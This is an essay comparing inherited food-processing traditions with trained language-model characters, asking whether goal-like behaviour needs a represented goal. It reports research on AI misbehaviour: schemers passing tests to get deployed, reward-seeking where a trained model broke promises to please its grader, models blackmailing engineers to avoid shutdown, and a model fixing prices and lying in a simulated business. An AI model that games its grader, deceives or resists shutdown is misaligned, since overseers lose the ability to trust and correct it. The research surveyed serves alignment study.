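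Within a lifetime, a tradition can be very persistent but completely inflexible. Over many generations it behaves a little more like something with a goal, because people introduce variations, the better ones spread, and a useless step may eventually disappear. But copying can favour a variation only after it has affected people's lives. If a drought made the roots more toxic, a cook who was worried about poison could let her next batch stand for an extra day. The customary wait would lengthen only after people who already happened to wait longer had stayed healthier and others had imitated them. This process never needs a state that specifies low cyanide as the goal.

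### Goals as the best prediction

All this assumes that a goal is some kind of inner state. *Interpretationists*, such as Dennett and Davidson, deny that a goal must be separately represented. On their view, roughly, a system wants something if treating it as wanting that thing makes the best sense of what it does.

Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the *intentional stance*. You work out what a rational agent in the system's position would believe and want, and expect the system to act accordingly. He also describes a *design stance*, in which you predict that a thing will do what its designer, or natural selection, shaped it to do. *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory* quotes his claim that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon" but can be discerned only by using the intentional stance. Systems that are predictable in this way may work differently inside.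 Millikan explains in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* that one might look up responses in an enormous chart and another might process sentences in its head.

Even for an interpretationist, having a goal takes more than ordinary behavior that fits it. On an ordinary day, "she wants to remove the poison" and "she wants sour bread" both predict that the cook will wait. The predictions differ only in unusual situations, such as those in the table of her possible reasons. An interpretationist would therefore want the same experiments as anyone else, but would interpret the results differently. If the cook consistently acted like someone trying to remove poison, an interpretationist would say that she had that goal and that there was no further fact to look for inside her.

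Rigid behaviour also does badly by this standard. Millikan observes that tortoises are built in smart ways but are not very smart, since they handle most situations with the same few tricks. More rational animals can respond to the same immediate situation in different helpful ways, depending on the wider circumstances. The maize cook does this when she considers the age of the grain. A fixed two-day wait is more like the tortoise's shell, which is well designed but doesn't make the tortoise smart.

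Dennett is willing to take the intentional stance even towards natural selection, which he calls Mother Nature. von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, objects that attributing beliefs to Mother Nature adds nothing, because she just does what she "desires" to do. The same objection applies to a tradition. The copying model already predicts when the wait will spread or disappear. Adding that the tradition wants safe bread and believes in waiting doesn't improve these predictions, and would wrongly lead one to expect the tradition to change quickly on news that the roots are harmless.

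Davidson's version allows even fewer things to have goals. He held that an interpreter working out a stranger's beliefs from scratch must find the stranger largely coherent and rational. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, he also concluded that only creatures in communication with others can think. The Tukanoan women would clearly have goals on this view, but thermostats, cuckoo chicks and traditions would not.

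One of Millikan's two complaints about relying on prediction alone is that it doesn't explain anything. If all the boys in a room were born on weekdays, you can predict that Johnny, who is one of them, was too, but you haven't explained why. Similarly, a cook may behave like someone who wants safe bread, but that doesn't explain what makes her behave that way.

Her other complaint is about extending a pattern to new cases. If the marks on a visible corner of a sheet of paper matched the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm, you would be justified in expecting the rest of the sheet to show the rest of the city only if you thought somebody had drawn a map. The same problem arises with a procedure that has always produced safe bread. If the women are watching for poison, they will process unusually toxic roots for longer, but if they are watching for sourness, they will stop once the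 dough is sour enough, and the bread may be dangerous. Years of safe bread from ordinary roots fit both possibilities, so deciding between them requires other evidence, such as what the women say, what they do in unusual cases, or how the custom arose.

### What follows on each view

If the premises are true and functions are selected effects, the argument proves that a practice can have a purpose nobody has in mind, but not that anyone is wrong about her own purposes. Millikan's *On the Rumored Takeover by the Genes and the Memes* distinguishes the purposes of genes, of copied ideas and habits, and of persons. The purpose of the wait can be to remove cyanide, as the purpose of a heart is to pump blood, while the woman's own purpose in waiting is to make good bread.

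If a goal must be an inner state that guides the choice of means, the argument proves the narrower conclusion about steps only with a stricter third premise. Researchers would have to rule out women who trust the whole recipe to keep their families well, people who adopted it to be as healthy as their neighbours, and any council that decided on it. They would also have to rule out a forgotten inventor, at least if the claim is that nobody ever had the end in mind.

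For Dennett, whether the women have the goal of removing poison depends on how flexible their behaviour is. If they wait no matter what they learn about the roots, there is no good reason to credit them with that goal, and the argument succeeds. If they adjust as skilfully as someone who had the goal, then they have it, even if they have no inner representation of it. The argument can therefore show him that people may reliably produce a result without aiming at it, but not that people who behave in every way as if they had an aim could lack it.

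Davidson could accept the argument as showing only that the women lack one reason for waiting. They would still be agents with beliefs and desires, and an interpreter who understood them would say that they wait because they want good bread.

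## What the comparison shows about trained characters

The history of a trained character is much better known than that of a tradition. The companies that build language models know how they made their characters and have published part of the method.

### How a language model gets a character

Developers first train a network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that good prediction requires some grasp of the people in the text. Suppose that in a story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story sensibly, the network has to allow for what each of them knows and wants. After this stage, the network can produce a great many characters, but none is its default.

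In the next stage, *post-training*, the network writes the assistant's side of conversations with users. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then score the answers it writes and adjust it to make high-scoring kinds more likely. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) also sets out the values that Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, wants the character to have. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document directly in training, both to produce artificial training texts and to rank answers.

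Marks and colleagues at Anthropic think that post-training mostly selects and refines a character the network could already produce. On their account, each training example is evidence about what sort of person is speaking. This would explain why models trained to slip security holes into code also began to express a wish to harm people, since someone who sabotages code is more likely than average to be malicious. The wider change did not appear when the training examples included a user openly asking for insecure code, presumably because doing what someone asks is no sign of malice.

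The finished network serves many users at once. Each conversation is a separate instance of the character, and what happens in one normally doesn't affect the others, although some systems add a shared memory. The instances resemble one another because they all run on the same *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts.

### The parallel with traditions

| | Tradition | Trained character |
|---|---|---|
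| Variation | Cooks soak their roots for different lengths of time | The network gives different answers to the same request |
| Selection | People copy those who are healthier or more respected | Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and developers reject versions they dislike |
| Transmission | Learners watch and listen to their elders | New models learn from text by and about older ones |
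| Persistence | The custom outlives each cook | The character reappears after each conversation ends |

Selection can even follow the same equation. Suppose a network gives one of two kinds of answer, and p is the chance that it gives the first. In an idealised form of reinforcement learning, each update multiplies the odds of the first kind by e^s, where s is the size of the training step times the difference in average score. When s is small, this is very nearly

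p′ = p + s p(1 − p)

which is also the equation for villagers who copy their healthier neighbours. With s at 0.02, the 295 rounds that took the village three centuries might take a training run only days.

If p is zero, it stays at zero, because training can't reward an answer the network never gives. Similarly, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris think many current models finish training without cheating in ways that would have raised their scores, because the models never happened to try (*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, 2025).

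A stranger parallel is *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, where a trait passes from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment, the researchers told a "teacher" model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers like 845, 778, 982. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, which never mentioned the trait. The student sometimes acquired the trait, and might answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

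This resembles a mother passing on a custom without explaining its purpose, but the mechanism is different. Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when teacher and student came from different base models. The numbers apparently work only by nudging a network towards a close relative, not by carrying a hidden message that any attentive reader could learn. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by adjusting a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains customers' models, so outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA also explains the results from that service. If it does, subliminal learning may play little part in how companies form their main characters.

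The subliminal learning experiment also doesn't show how the student model represents the trait it acquires. The student might represent cats as its favourite animal just as fully as a model trained on a thousand essays praising cats. The trait also benefited nobody, so the experiment shows that a trait can be passed on without explanation, but not that it can be selected for a benefit nobody notices.

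### Where the parallel breaks down

Training is much more precise than payoff-biased copying. It calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the score, then adjusts all the weights slightly to raise it. Training can still reinforce useless features if they regularly accompany high scores. But each update to the single network affects every later instance, so a good habit doesn't have to survive forgetful learners or bad luck in a small village. Training can therefore preserve much smaller advantages than copying can, provided they affect the score. Harm to users that takes years to appear won't affect the score unless developers find a way to measure it.

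Developers also have their own aims. Claude's developers are known and have published their intentions, whereas a tradition's inventor may be forgotten. If the character reliably protects users, somebody intended this, and on Millikan's theory the behaviour could get its function from that intention. Such cases resemble a factory more than the two-day wait. But some traits are unintended. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a coding model that earns points for passing tests, some of which are faulty. Training will push it towards passing the faulty ones too, whatever its developers wanted. Only unplanned aims like this one are comparable to a benefit that nobody in a tradition has noticed.

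The third difference is that models read explanations of why they should behave as they do, while a girl who learns breadmaking by watching may never hear any. Anthropic wrote its constitution with Claude as the main reader, and expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts such as virtue and wisdom. Claude Opus 4.5 retained the text in enough detail that Richard Weiss got it to reproduce the document in late 2025, before Anthropic had released it (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Descriptions can also change behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it used German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

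A trained character is thus more likely than a cassava cook to have some representation of the official reason for what it does. That reason may still not guide it, just as the Fijian women's stories about harmed babies probably came after the taboos. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and models can behave very badly despite their training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) recalls that, in fictional test scenarios, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

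### Three explanations of an apparent aim

Suppose a character nearly always warns people who ask about cleaning products not to mix bleach with ammonia. The warning may be a *trained habit*, set off by any mention of bleach, with nothing in the network that represents the user's safety as an end. Or the network may represent the user's safety as the *character's own goal* and produce the warning as a means to it. Or the goal may be to *satisfy the grader*, the person or program that scores the answers, and the character gives the warning because answers with warnings score well. Similarly, a cook might let her dough stand because that is how people make bread, because she wants to remove the poison, or because her neighbours will judge the loaf.

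Mallen and Shlegeris offer a *behavioral selection model* for thinking about which of these training would favour. Its principle is that a pattern inside an AI gains influence if it leads to behaviour that causes training or developers to select it. They identify three kinds of motivation that could do as well as possible under this pressure. *Reward-seekers* pursue a high score for its own sake. They belong to a wider class, *fitness-seekers*, which pursue selection itself or something close to it. *Schemers* want something that being selected would help them get, such as long-term power, and behave well in training so that developers will deploy them. *Kludges* are patchworks of narrower drives that together earn high scores, and some of these drives may be mere routines.

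| Explanation | Why the warning appears | Nearest category in the behavioral selection model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained habit | A mention of bleach sets it off | Part of a kludge |
| The character's own goal | It protects the user | The motivation that developers intended |
| Satisfying the grader | It earns a high score | Reward-seeker |

A schemer would combine two of these explanations, because it would please the grader to reach a goal of its own.

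Flawed scoring puts the intended motivation at a disadvantage. Suppose the grader prefers a worse answer in 5 tasks out of 100. A model that always does what is best for the user will get top marks on 95 tasks, while one that always does what the grader prefers will get them on all 100. A kludge of habits could also get top marks on all 100 if it included a suitable habit for each of the grader's faults. But habits fail in unfamiliar situations, where a model with a general goal could still work out what would score well, so more varied training should favour general goals.

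Mallen and Shlegeris leave open whether the highest-scoring motivation will win. Training stops well short of perfect scores, and models still take much of their behaviour from the human text they first learned to predict. Written principles may also favour the intended values early in training. Developers can also test a model before releasing it, for example by offering it a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept and reveal its motivation, but a schemer might recognise the risk of exposure and refuse.

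The model can't show whether any of this involves a represented goal, because Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" only to describe how an AI's outputs depend on its inputs. On their definition, even a tendency to close brackets in code can count as a motivation. A reward-seeker in their sense might represent its score and plan how to raise it, or might only behave as if it did.

The explanation could also lie outside the character. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play a version of Alice who lies. It could also play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. It would then reliably conceal information it has, although neither character lied.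 The developers in this thought experiment wanted the concealment, but the example still shows that a character's honesty does not guarantee the honesty of the system that produces it.

### Why consistency does not settle the matter

If each of the three explanations predicts the right warning 99 percent of the time, ten thousand conversations that all contain it give no more support to the explanation that the character cares about users than to the other two. Which explanation is correct still matters, because they can predict very different behaviour elsewhere. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, warns that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes once a model is in use, depending on what motivated it.

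The conversations aren't independent evidence either, because instances running on the same weights are much more closely related than neighbouring cuisines (Galton's problem). Studying a thousand instances is a little like interviewing one cook a thousand times. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the warnings were luck or came from one user's instructions, but it is little help in identifying what in the network produces them.

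Traditions don't show that trained characters lack goals, either. Even if the argument from tradition succeeds, it doesn't show how often goal-like behaviour occurs without a represented goal, or that any particular case is an example. Similarly, the possibility that cuckoo chicks have no goals isn't evidence that surgeons have none.

Characters are also much more flexible than traditions. A custom may take centuries to adapt to new circumstances, whereas a language model can change its plan within a single reply. According to Marks and colleagues, coding assistants look through a program's files for information they need. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to maximise the profits of a simulated business, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. Fixed habits would be unlikely to produce such varied methods, so this is fairly good evidence that a model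 can pursue a goal within one conversation. But that goal came from the instructions. A value that appears in every conversation, like protecting users, might also work as a goal or might be a habit, so each such value needs its own evidence.

### What would have the goal?

Philosophers disagree about what in a language model could have a goal. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers argues for the *thread*, a conversation together with the memory it builds up, over the more obvious candidate, the model itself (the network with its weights). In his terms, a system has "quasi-desires" if its behaviour makes sense as that of something with desires, whether or not the desires are real. Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026) gives his reasons for rejecting the model: it is an abstract object, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves very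 differently in different contexts. The hardware is no better a candidate, because companies spread single conversations over several machines and run many conversations on each machine.

A thread can continue even if the company switches to another model partway through. Beckmann and Butlin think it is a mistake to allow this, and prefer the instance, the model as it runs in one conversation. They cite an experiment in which Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it". Before the network produced the first word of the line, it represented the last one, "rabbit", and this guided the words in between. If another model took over halfway, it would receive the words so far but not the plan, and might choose a different rhyme.

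The interpretationists Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman also attribute desires to instances. Beckmann and Butlin explain that Goldstein and Lederman expect an instance to want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to want whatever its instructions tell it to pursue. In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Goldstein worries that much talk about personas comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs and desires that fits the whole model.

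Beckmann and Butlin nevertheless think characters may matter, because an instance can change character during a conversation. After a long exchange about its inner experience, the open model Qwen 3 32B called itself a "ghost in the machine" in ten replies out of ten. Beckmann and Butlin then made the stored traces of its earlier replies more like those of the default assistant, without changing the text of the conversation, and the model called itself a language model all ten times.

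Beckmann and Butlin also cite Gilg and colleagues, who found a pattern of activity that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, the pattern was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but in an "evil" character it was strong for phishing. The preference seems to depend on which character is active. Beckmann and Butlin therefore add two candidates, the character as it appears in one conversation and the machinery that produces that character in every conversation. The second works only if a network has a few stable characters with real boundaries between them, and the evidence for this is still limited.

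An experiment described by Marks and colleagues makes it harder to claim that only the character has preferences. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the character likes and a harmful one it dislikes. Although the network was completing the user's words, not the character's, it predicted the result that led to the task the character likes 88 percent of the time and the other result 1 percent of the time. Across many variants, the network from before post-training usually predicted the two results about equally often. Perhaps the network itself has acquired preferences, or perhaps the character's traits affect everything the network writes.

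Some philosophers doubt that characters have minds at all. Jonathan Birch calls the lasting conversational partner an illusion, partly because several models may contribute to one conversation. Keeling and Street (2026) argue against this view in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. *Fictionalism about Personas* instead treats personas as fictional characters that the model generates. Claude's wish to protect users would then be like Hamlet's wish for revenge, which helps readers predict the plot even though nobody actually has that wish.

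Asking the character what its "I" refers to is unlikely to help. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to use "I" for their weights, a single instance, a whole family of models, a goal or a preference. If developers can train a model to give any of these answers, its answer is poor evidence of which is right.

What it means for a goal to persist depends on what has the goal. If goals belong to instances or threads, Claude's goal of protecting users ends with each conversation, and only the weights' tendency to produce new agents with a matching goal lasts. Similarly, a village may for a thousand years contain women who want good bread, although each woman's wish ends by the time she dies. If goals belong to the machinery behind the character, a single bearer could have the same goal in every conversation. Researchers might hope to find such a goal in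 the weights, as well as in the activity of one conversation.

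## Testing whether a character's apparent aim is represented

Researchers can test a language model as they would test a Tukanoan cook, by changing the circumstances so that the usual behaviour no longer serves the supposed end and seeing whether the model follows the behaviour or the end. With a model, they can also copy the network, train each copy to believe something different, and put both in the same situation. This closely resembles an experiment nobody can run on a cook, which would involve making two identical copies of her, convincing one that her roots are harmless and the other that they are deadly, and comparing how long they wait.

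Take the character that warns people not to mix bleach with ammonia, and suppose that the warning comes from a trained habit, from the character's own goal of keeping users safe, or from a goal of satisfying the grader. These predict different behaviour in the following situations:

| Situation | Trained habit | Own goal | Satisfying the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "bleach" is coloured water for a play, and the model believes the grader rewards warnings | Warns | Does not warn | Warns |
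| A manual in the conversation says that an invented cleaner gives off poisonous gas when it touches copper, and the model believes the grader rewards warnings | Does not warn | Warns | Warns |
| The bleach and ammonia are real, and the model believes the grader marks warnings down | Warns | Warns | Does not warn |

The test uses an invented cleaner because a model's training data covers nearly every real household danger, and the model may have learned a habit for each. But a broad enough habit, such as warning whenever the word "poisonous" appears, would still pass. Researchers would therefore also need cases where a warning is the wrong response. If the user has already mixed the two and is coughing, a model that aims to keep her safe should tell her to get out into fresh air.

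The complications in the cook's case apply here too. A model that doubts the story about the play may warn the user because its goal is to protect her. A model with both goals would warn in the first two situations, so only the third would show which goal is stronger. The answers may also follow no pattern. An entry on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* asks whether failing AI systems pursue goals nobody intended or are a "hot mess" whose actions further no goal.

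### Coins, keys and hints

The first experiments of this kind used video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play a game in which it earned points only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the network dodged enemies and obstacles as skilfully as before, but it ran to the right-hand end and mostly ignored the coin. They call it *goal misgeneralization* when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

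In another game, the network earned points for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the network tended to gather all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. A third network learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Its perfect behaviour in training was consistent with following either the colour or the shape. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time.

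These experiments show what the behaviour was not aimed at, but they are weaker evidence that the networks represented some other goal, because Langosco and colleagues define goals by behaviour. Roughly, they count a system as goal-directed if its path through the game is more likely for a reward maximiser than for a mechanism with no goal. A network that had only learned to keep right and jump over obstacles might meet this definition.

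Moving the coin in just 2 percent of the training levels made the network much more likely to go after it. Rarer exceptions may have no effect, because if the coin moves in one level out of a thousand, ignoring it lowers the network's average score by at most 0.1 percent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes judging a network by its largest shortfall on any level. A network that ignored the moved coin would lose the entire score for that level. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can survive training for a high average score, but not training that succeeds in minimising the largest shortfall. In small grid worlds, existing methods for minimising the largest shortfall were more robust than training for the average, though they didn't always find the ideal solution.

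Language models can pick up the wrong lesson in a similar way. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6. Each question came with a hint that "another person" had suggested one of the four answers. They rewarded only correct answers and varied how often the hint was right, from 10 to 90 percent of the time across models. Each model answered 1,600 training questions eight times each. They then tested each model on 512 questions with wrong hints. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one.

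This looks like a habit of copying the hint, which used to lead to correct answers and now leads to wrong ones. But the model might still be aiming for the right answer and have a mistaken belief about the adviser. If it can't do the sum, it has a 25 percent chance of guessing the answer, so it would do better to trust an adviser who is right half the time. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could use sums that the model reliably solves without hints, or convince it that the adviser is guessing. If it still copied the hint, habit would be the better explanation.

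Soubki and colleagues also show why a trait's spread says so little about what lies behind it. Let t be 1 for answers that show a trait and 0 for those that don't, and let ω be an answer's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. The change in the trait's frequency is then the covariance of the two:

Δp = Cov(ω, t) = p(1 − p)(ω₁ − ω₀)

where ω₁ and ω₀ are the averages for answers with and without the trait. The first part is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. The second is the village copying model again, with s equal to ω₁ − ω₀. A trait spreads if it goes with higher-scoring answers, whether or not it causes the high scores.

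The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same idea to predict how common various behaviours would become during reinforcement learning, based on how common they were beforehand and how much better they scored. This worked better than using the starting frequency alone, and it did not require knowing what, if anything, the model was trying to do.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

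Researchers can test whether a model seeks its grader's approval by changing what it believes the grader likes. Samuel Marks and colleagues did something close to this in 2025, when they trained a model towards a hidden objective. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Marks's group trained the model on artificial documents about what reward models (programs that score answers) prefer, and that the model generalised to behave accordingly, including in cases that training had never rewarded. A mere habit, formed through reward, would not predict the behaviour in those cases.

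Documents can also change a model's behaviour simply by giving it a description to imitate. The model that answered in German as "Pangolin" had only read that Pangolin answers in German. Similarly, a model that reads about AI systems obeying their graders may imitate them without seeking anyone's approval. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore wrote documents that described only what graders and others like, and checked the outlines by hand for any mention of models acting on those preferences.

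The first tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to build a list in one compact line or in a longer loop. One copy of a model read thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader prefers the compact line and users prefer the loop. Another copy read documents with those preferences reversed. A model with a fixed habit should write the same code in both cases. A model whose aim is to please users should write the form that users prefer in the documents it read, and one whose aim is to please the grader should write the form that the grader prefers.

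The researchers included two opposed preferences because their first attempts, with only one, had failed. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European law favoured the compact line. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse European law, so it wrote compact lines. A model that aimed only to serve users could similarly infer that users share the grader's taste.

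Højmark and colleagues then tried the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing lean towards graders. That may be right, but an error in this direction could make a test find reward-seeking where there is none. The error matters less when researchers compare stages of one training run, because a constant lean would affect every stage equally.

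The main experiment made that comparison with four stages of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later stages sided more with the grader against users, leadership and European law. The results changed comparatively little between stages in conflicts between two of those other parties.

Højmark and colleagues also tested something more serious than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise this often:

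| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A habit of keeping promises or a goal of being honest would have produced low numbers everywhere. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, gave the same result.

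The late model already broke the promise about 87 percent of the time before it read any documents, so the striking change is the fall to 9 percent. The early model broke it much less often after reading either set of documents than before. The researchers suspect that reading so much text about honesty makes any model more honest, which is another reason to look at the difference between the copies more than at either number.

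The main objection is that later stages may absorb the documents better, or may reason for longer and so remember them more often. Højmark and colleagues examined these possibilities and concluded that they don't explain the trend. The small change in conflicts that did not involve the grader supports this conclusion, because better memory should also have strengthened any preference between users and leadership. Still, the trend was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the experiment provides little evidence about the released o3, which went through other training.

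An outside attempt to repeat the result, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. It was a project for a training course, and Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, so it doesn't show that the o3 result was wrong. But it is evidence against assuming that reinforcement learning always has this effect. Training models to cheat on tests also seems to matter, though how much varies. On one style feature, it raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

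The o3 result is the best behavioural evidence here of a represented goal. Training had not rewarded the model for following these particular invented preferences, yet the model combined them with information about its situation and chose its means accordingly, sometimes writing out its reasoning. A cook would be doing much the same if she waited longer as soon as she learned that her roots were unusually toxic.

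The experiment can't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or, like a schemer, as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also cautions that fitness-seekers of any kind are far from certain to arise.

### Why variety could help or hurt

Varied training corrected the network that ran past the coin, but it may encourage a model to seek approval. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) gives a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

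A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose training consists of 200 updates, and each makes a successful strategy 5 percent more common relative to unsuccessful ones. With one kind of task, a habit suited to that task and a general strategy of pleasing the grader both grow about 17,000-fold (1.05²⁰⁰), so whichever was more common at first stays ahead. With 20 equally frequent kinds of task, each kind comes up in only ten updates, so the habit suited to it grows 1.6-fold (1.05¹⁰). The general strategy still grows in all 200 updates and can overtake the habits even if it was very rare at the start.

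*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, reaches a similar hypothesis using a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out rarer and still win if the training is diverse enough. The argument assumes that what a model learns about pleasing the grader in one task carries over to the others. According to one comment on the post, reward-seeking has the advantage only if it transfers better than the skills for each task can be learned. Another comment points out that arithmetic also generalises well and is not reward-seeking. So variety in training favours general abilities and many kinds of general goals, perhaps including a real concern for users.

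In the coin game, running to the right sometimes earns nothing once the coin moves, so training discourages it. But adding more levels, tasks or conversations can't discourage the motive of pleasing the grader, because the grader awards the score and pleasing it always earns a high one.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports a more hopeful result, that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios with desirable traits also produced good behaviour in other areas. This is evidence that the training taught more than a collection of narrow habits. But the same problem applies, because a character that cares about people and one that wants approval would both generalise this way if graders in those other areas would also like the good behaviour.

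### Looking inside the model

Internal evidence could help where behaviour does not separate the explanations. One method uses *persona vectors*, which a group of researchers introduced in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that they rely on personality traits corresponding to directions in a model's internal activity. Starting from a description of a trait in ordinary language, the method collects activity from two contrasting groups of responses and subtracts one average from the other:

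persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Researchers can use the vector to monitor the trait. They can also add a positive multiple of the vector to the model's activity to strengthen the trait, or a negative multiple to suppress it. They can do this while the model is running, without retraining it.

A persona vector for protectiveness would show that something inside the network correlates with protective answers, but that might be a goal or a gentle tone. Likewise, a brain scan might show that a cook thinks of poison whenever she makes bread, but not whether that is why she waits.

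Changing a model's internal activity is more informative than observing it. Suppose researchers suppressed the representation of danger to the user, and the model stopped warning people about the invented cleaner but could still explain what the manual says about copper. That representation would probably have been guiding the warnings. If the model still warned people about bleach, those warnings might be a habit.

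Højmark and colleagues cite something similar from Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5. Researchers there found that the model's internal activity differed between tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on, and that this difference grew over training. When they steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training score fell, which suggests that the model was using the representation to earn its score. But any interference might lower the score, so the right comparison is an equally large push in an unrelated direction.

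Such methods can also detect what doesn't appear in a model's output. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's output had mentioned one. Being aware of a grader isn't in itself a goal, since a student can know that an exam counts and still be interested in the subject.

The tools are improving, but nobody can yet determine a model's goals directly from its internals. Anthropic describes training Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, and finding thoughts that do not appear in its output. But in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says his team at Google DeepMind no longer aims to understand models completely. He argues for methods that researchers can check on concrete tasks, and cites a case where simple steering worked better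 than more complex techniques.

The limits of these tools matter most for a negative result. If researchers search a network for a goal of protecting users and find nothing, the goal may be absent, or it may take a form their tools can't detect. A positive result is easier to trust, provided that changing the representation changes the behaviour as expected if it encodes that goal.

### What models say about themselves

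Unlike a cuckoo chick, a trained character can answer when someone asks why it did something, but its answer may describe the usual reason for such behaviour instead of what caused its own. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that a Claude model said it had added two numbers by the method taught in school, although its internal activity showed that it had used a different one. The model had presumably read many explanations of the school method but no description of the method it actually used.

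The model described its method incorrectly, but its sum was correct, and it did have something that reliably added numbers. So a false explanation doesn't show that a goal is missing. People can also do a task better than they can explain it, as when the students in Lille improved their wheels but not their scores on the questions. Similarly, a character may protect users for the sake of their safety but explain its reasons badly. It may also act from habit, even if it can describe the constitution's reasons perfectly.

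The reasoning that many models write before they answer is more useful because it can influence what they do next, but it is still incomplete. In Højmark and colleagues' tests for reward-seeking, the reasoning from two stages of o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 percent of runs, but the models took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. At least some of those actions therefore came without any mention of it.

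A model's stated aim may also match its behaviour when its actual aim is different. In one run that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, a model concluded that it should side with users because graders would reward that. If it had then said that it cared about users, its words would have matched its choice, but both would have come from the goal of satisfying the grader. This is partly why the researchers instilled beliefs through training rather than just stating the grader's preferences in the prompt, where a model could recognise a test.

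In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) hopes that a specially trained AI could answer questions such as whether a model has an objective it would not disclose, and whether its written reasoning only justifies an answer it had already reached. Part of his plan is to turn each question into a criterion that researchers can test.

Self-reports could go through the same process. Researchers could ask a character what it would do if its grader began to mark down safety warnings, then give a copy of the character that belief and watch what it does. They could repeat this for many values and situations, and have another model predict the results from the character's past behaviour alone. If the character consistently predicted the results better than the other model, its reports would contain some information about what guides it that its past behaviour does not reveal.
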